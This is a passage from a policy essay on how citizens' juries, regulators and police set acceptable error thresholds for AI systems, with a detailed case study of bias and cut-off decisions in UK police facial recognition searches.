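Some experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. The British jurors had no special knowledge of AI when they arrived, but they found a weakness in the kidney system. Transplant records describe people who were well enough to receive a kidney, so the system might misjudge sicker patients who could still benefit.

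Anthropic's experiment is less encouraging. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots that included them had produced poor data, even when the researchers tried to explain the subject. But the pilot participants had a web page to read, whereas the British jurors had five days and could question the experts. Ordinary people can probably judge the stakes of an AI system if someone pays for the time to teach them.

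A harder problem is that participants learn about the system from people the organisers choose. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that mini-publics deliberate well and are not easily manipulated by how elites frame an issue. But resisting a slanted argument is easier than noticing that an option is missing. The ICO admits that some experts consider the choice it gave jurors between accuracy and explanations a false one, because highly accurate systems can sometimes provide explanations. It also accepts that it arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about how robust the systems were, to give jurors a clear choice.

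The Swiss assembly had a different weakness. The EPFL AI Center organised it and helped pay for it, and one of the centre's professors gave the main introduction to AI. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. They may have learned that some of their fears were mistaken, but the result would be more convincing if the professor had not worked for the centre.

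The British organisers took better precautions. Three people with no stake in the outcome checked the materials for bias, the researchers who analysed the discussions had not designed the juries, and the materials are public. An assembly that sets an error limit should have at least these protections, and its members should be able to reject all the options or ask for another.

### Small samples and cost

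Thirty-six jurors are enough to detect a strong public preference but not a narrow one. If they had been a random sample, the 31 votes for System C in the stroke case would suggest that at least 70% of the public would choose it after the same process. The 20 votes for System B in recruitment would be compatible with public support of anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose B, while in Manchester each of the three systems got six votes.

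Anyone who had run only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear verdict. A government that wants an error limit from a mini-public should therefore run several and compare their results. If they all chose ratios between 150 and 250, it could use 200 with some confidence, but if the ratios ranged from 20 to 2,000, it would know that the public had not agreed on a limit.

Running several juries is expensive. Payments to the British jurors came to £18,900, not counting staff, experts and rooms. No health service could afford to run several juries for every program it bought, but it wouldn't have to, because one set of juries could choose a ratio of misses to false alarms for all melanoma programs. Regulators could then apply that ratio to each new product for several years.

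Technology could make larger groups affordable. In 2022, Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could help mini-publics grow beyond the usual tens or hundreds of people. But AI summaries can distort what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values expressed by leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI for this purpose, but concedes that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and doesn't show that the tools work reliably elsewhere. For now, people should check any AI summary that affects an error limit against the original discussion.

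### Sponsors who ignore the result

Most of these exercises have had little effect on the companies that paid for them. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public about AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Other developers may not have consulted the public at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Elon Musk's xAI had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk, and gave it a score of zero for this.

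A sponsor can have good reasons to reject a recommendation, such as a conflict with the law. Before the first meeting, the sponsor can commit to accepting the result or rejecting it only for specified reasons. A government has an advantage as a sponsor because it can write this commitment into law and make companies follow the result. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*). If the Irish government agrees, it could ask the assembly for a specific limit and promise to respond to it, though EU law would restrict how far Ireland could regulate on its own.

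### Risks that cross borders

A jury in Manchester can reasonably choose a limit for a British hospital, but a virus made with an AI model's help could kill people in countries that had no say in the model's release. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. They argue that many countries and companies would prefer to slow down together but don't trust their rivals to do so. Independent evaluators could check who was keeping to an agreement. But if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to believe the results.

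A global assembly would be more credible than a company, but there would be no authority to carry out its decisions. A group of 100 people chosen by lot from the whole world would include about four Americans, and the United States might well ignore a limit it disliked. Landemore compares a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which activists and governments have used for decades to criticise abuses. That kind of influence may be too slow to affect a model that a company plans to release next month.

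The European Union is a more promising place to start, because its institutions can turn recommendations into law across 27 countries. It already holds citizens' panels with members from different countries. One, on democratic resilience, met for three sessions, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. A similar panel could tell the AI Office how much systemic risk Europeans would accept.

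### When affected people should count for more

The majority in a representative sample can outvote the people who suffer most of the errors. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warns that minority groups, including Black people and other ethnic minorities, are especially exposed to the risks of AI. Suppose a face search wrongly matches one ethnic group, 5% of the population, much more often than others. If 40% of that group and 90% of everyone else accept the limit on false matches, the limit has 87.5% support overall. Most of those supporters would benefit from more arrests with little risk of being arrested by mistake.

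Organisers of health juries have disagreed about whether to include patients. *Societal views on using risk-based innovations to inform cancer screening* describes three juries that excluded anyone who had had cancer. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes one that deliberately combined members of the public with carers and people living with cancer. Excluding patients makes sense if their experience might dominate the discussion of a service that everyone pays for. But it also removes the people who know best what a late diagnosis is like, so they should at least appear as witnesses.

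Affected people don't all want the same thing. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women told interviewers that they could forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer much more easily than they could forgive an AI system. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, people with a serious eye condition ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and having a second check, and cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision. Several commented that nobody should use AI for this at all, but the rankings did not show that preference. The methods may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because ranking forced patients to make trade-offs and the interviews did not.

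Affected people have the strongest claim to extra weight in deliberation when they bear most of the harm, get little of the benefit and can't avoid the system. All three are true of people whom a face search tends to misidentify. The claim is weaker for melanoma patients who want a program to flag almost every mole, because people with psoriasis would then wait longer for treatment. An assembly that heard only from melanoma patients would probably accept too many false alarms for each melanoma found.

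Requiring a small group's agreement as well as the majority's would give that group more weight. Under the scoring rule from Anthropic's experiment, the face-search limit would score 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), so it would fail despite its 87.5% support. But a group that could block every limit could also block a system that made fewer mistakes than the police officers it replaced. A narrower veto would avoid this by letting the group reject only limits that left its members more likely to be wrongfully arrested than they are now.

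## Publishing, challenging and revising a threshold

Some of the people a threshold affects will disagree with it, however carefully a jury, regulator or company chooses it, and later evidence may prove them right. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied a similar problem in American health care in the 1990s. Insurers can't pay for every treatment, and people with different values won't agree on a principle for choosing between patients. Daniels and Sabin argued that patients still have good reason to accept a refusal if the decision meets four conditions, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". The table applies these conditions to AI.

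| Condition | In health care | For an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them | Whoever sets the threshold publishes the number, the way testers measure it and the reasons for it |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can recognise the reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources | The reasons concern harms and benefits to everyone affected, including people who never use the system |
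| Revision and appeals | Patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer can change it in response to new evidence or arguments | People who bear the errors can challenge the threshold itself, as well as a single mistake |
| Enforcement | Somebody ensures that the insurer meets the other three conditions | A body independent of the developer and the user can inspect the decision and compel changes |

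A reason can be relevant to people even if it doesn't convince them. Patients who want a stricter limit on wrong drug doses can still accept that leaving a ward without the software for a year would be a reason against it. They have much less reason to care about the supplier's profits.

### The accuracy of police face searches

British police can use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs of people they have arrested. Forces make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how closely each photograph resembles the suspect and lists those that score above a cut-off. A trained operator and an investigating officer then check the list. They should treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence before acting on it.

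The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of an official test of the software, made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, sometimes with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and sometimes without. The false-match columns show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database returned at least one person.

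| Cut-off | People found, if in the database | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

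The trade-off between missing suspects and returning false matches depends on who the suspect is. Suppose police make 1,000 searches for white suspects and 1,000 for Black women, and half of each group are in the database. By the laboratory's figures, lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.80 would find about 9 more of the white suspects, and 0.2 more searches would return a false match. It would find 7 more of the Black women, but about 44 more searches would return a false match.

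A false match can harm an innocent person in the database, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the suspect. The laboratory also estimated that, if suspects had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people the police arrest, Black women would make up 1% of suspects but 9% of the people wrongly ranked first at a cut-off of 0.70. At any given cut-off, false matches are probably more common in real searches than in the test, because the police database is about a hundred times as large.

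### Raising and lowering the cut-off

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), Wilding and Boffey revealed how police chiefs had responded to the test. The chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered forces to use a higher cut-off that greatly reduced it. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher cut-off had reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

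At 25,000 searches a month, that would be 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The published figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. If most were, the police lost thousands of suspects a month, but if most were false, the higher cut-off protected innocent people and saved officers' time. Even at the highest cut-off in the table, the software found 91.9% of the volunteers who were in the database, so many of the lost matches may have been false. But CCTV images are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so police probably lost a larger share of true matches than the laboratory did.

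A chief constable sets the cut-off for all forces on the NPCC's behalf, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The policing minister said this in a written answer to Parliament (Jones (2026), in *Police*), and added that the Home Office issues no guidance on the setting.

### How the police decision compares with the four conditions

The authorities met the publicity condition late and only in part. Hanson (2025) stated in another written answer, *Biometrics*, that ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and had the laboratory's final report by April 2025. The Home Office published the results that December, but its summary did not mention that police had raised the cut-off and lowered it again. The Home Office and the NPCC also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off police were using.

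A careful reader can partly work it out. The summary states that, at the police's setting, the software found over 99% of the people who were in the database. In the laboratory's figures, it reaches that rate only at cut-offs of about 0.80 or below. At those cut-offs, at least 5.5% of searches for Black people who weren't in the database returned a false match.

The reasons for the reversal were partly relevant. Even someone at risk of a false match can recognise that catching offenders matters, but the number of leads is a poor measure of this because it includes leads to innocent people. Wilding's *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026) reports that police also argued the bias posed little risk because people make the final decisions. That argument depends on how well people check the matches. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match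 was only a lead, and that some acted on one without looking for enough other evidence (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026).

The forces had an effective right of appeal, since their complaints got the cut-off lowered within weeks. People in the database had no comparable way to challenge it. They didn't know about the cut-off, and many would never learn that the software had picked them out.

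Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, learned of the facial recognition match only after police arrested him in January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. They held him for almost 10 hours, although he thought the burglar in the footage looked about ten years younger (Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him once before. Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police, which denies that the arrest was unlawful. Even if he wins, the court may never consider whether the cut-off for a match was too low.

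Enforcement was weak too. The Home Office's *Options assessment* names seven bodies that oversee this kind of technology and calls the arrangement a fragmented "patchwork". The ICO, the data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after ministers did. According to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO has since audited five forces' use of face recognition and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

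The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a new watchdog and independent tests for bias. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. This would largely meet the enforcement condition, but Parliament has not yet passed the law.

### When to review a threshold

A threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. A model update is one reason to review it. After an upgrade to the police search software in 2021, the number of searches rose from nearly 20,000 that year to 85,000 in 2022. Even if the new version had halved the rate of false matches per search, the total number of false matches would have more than doubled.

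A new use can make the old test results irrelevant. The laboratory's test used only photographs, but Staffordshire Police has run searches with composite pictures, a modern version of the police sketch. One of the academics who developed the composite system told Wilding that recognition rates are very poor.

Users' reliance on the software can also change while the software stays the same, for instance if officers stop looking for other evidence. Police forces could monitor this by recording how often officers reject the software's suggestions and checking a sample of arrests.

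A serious incident should lead to a review, but not necessarily to a new threshold. At 300,000 searches a year, a limit of one wrongful arrest per 100,000 searches would still allow three a year, so a single case doesn't prove that the limit is wrong, though it may be useful evidence. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that software bias might have contributed to Choudhury's arrest, but an officer saw no need to raise the case for "wider organisational learning" because a strategic review was already under way. That review would have been better informed if forces had sent it such cases.

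An acceptable error rate may stop being acceptable once a better system exists. Police were still using a version of Cognitec's software from 2020, although the company had updated it several times (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the laboratory's test, Idemia's software found everyone in the database and produced no false matches for any group across a range of cut-offs, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office originally planned to try it with police in early 2026 and now expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027.

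Someone has to notice each of these changes, so a threshold should also have an expiry date that forces a review if nobody does.

### New evidence and lowered standards

A body that can revise a threshold can also lower it whenever a system fails. Suppose a regulator requires a melanoma program to find 95% of melanomas, and the program finds only 93%. If new research showed that a late diagnosis did less harm than doctors had thought, the regulator could reasonably lower the threshold to 92%. It would have had the same reason to do so if the program had passed. But the program's failure alone gives the regulator no new information about how many missed cancers patients should accept.

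Sometimes a failure does provide evidence about the limit. If every program failed, the regulator might conclude that 95% was out of reach and that keeping it would leave patients with no program. The police forces' complaints also provided evidence, because they showed that the higher cut-off reduced leads by three-quarters. But they did not show how many true matches the police had lost, or that false matches were less harmful than the chiefs had believed a month earlier.

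The police also appear never to have published an acceptance threshold. If they had promised that no more than 2% of searches for people outside the database would return a false match, whatever the suspect's ethnicity or sex, they would have had to abandon that limit openly to get more leads by using a cut-off of 0.80. In the laboratory's test, a cut-off of 0.85 would have met the limit, but 0.80 would not.

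Anyone who loosens a threshold after a failure should publish a reason that would have applied even if the system had passed. Someone who doesn't benefit from a pass should approve the change. These requirements would also help outsiders judge AI developers' changes to their own frameworks.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing a threshold has risks. Developers may train their systems to the test, and criminals who know a limit may stay just inside it.

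The first risk comes mainly from publishing the test questions. Learner drivers know how many mistakes they are allowed but not what traffic they will meet. A regulator can publish the maximum error rate, the reasons for it and the statistical method while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. Developers may still do no better than the limit requires, but the regulator can fix that by tightening the limit. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are representative, so an independent body should inspect them, and the regulator should publish them once it stops using them.

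The second risk is greater for decision cut-offs than for acceptance thresholds. If a bank announced that it blocked every payment with a fraud score above 0.7, criminals who could estimate the score would adjust their payments to stay below it. The bank can keep the cut-off secret but still publish the largest share of honest payments it is willing to block.

The police seem to have less reason to keep their cut-off secret. Burglars caught on camera can't easily tell how the software would score their faces, so knowing that the cut-off was 0.80 instead of 0.85 would hardly help them hide. Even if there were a good reason for secrecy, the police could have told the ICO the cut-off in confidence.

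Publicity might also discourage organisations from testing their systems, because they can't be embarrassed by a bias that nobody has measured. The best answer is to make testing compulsory, as the government now plans to do for police technology.

### Limits on outcomes

A fair procedure can still produce a bad threshold. The police could publish everything, hear every objection and answer to a strong watchdog, and still decide that catching more burglars was worth a high rate of false matches for Black women. The relevance condition wouldn't prevent this, since both sides would have relevant reasons. Legislators could rule out some outcomes in advance, much as constitutions protect certain rights from majority votes.

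A rule that limits how much error rates can differ between groups could make everyone worse off. In the laboratory's test, the false-match rate at a cut-off of 0.70 was 51.0% for Black people and 11.6% for white people, a ratio of about 4. At 0.80, the rates were 5.5% and 0.04%, a ratio of almost 140. A rule that allowed a ratio of up to 5 would therefore permit the 0.70 cut-off and forbid the 0.80 one, even though both groups' rates are far lower at 0.80. An absolute maximum error rate for every group, such as the 2% in the earlier example, avoids this problem.

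Another rule could require a system to show no statistically significant bias, which is how the Home Office describes its new software. This standard is weak because a small test can easily miss a real difference. At a cut-off of 0.85, the false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the laboratory had only 60 Black women in its sample and could not show that the difference was significant. The new software exceeded this standard, producing no false matches for any group.

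Legislators could also turn the narrow veto for affected groups into a general ban on settings that increase a group's risk of wrongful arrest. This rule would address the harm more directly, but police would have to record what led to each wrongful arrest, including those that had nothing to do with face recognition.

Somebody still has to choose the maximum, whether it is 2% or another figure. Parliament could set it in the planned law or name a body to do so. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the government's plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asks who will determine the "acceptability of individual technological applications".
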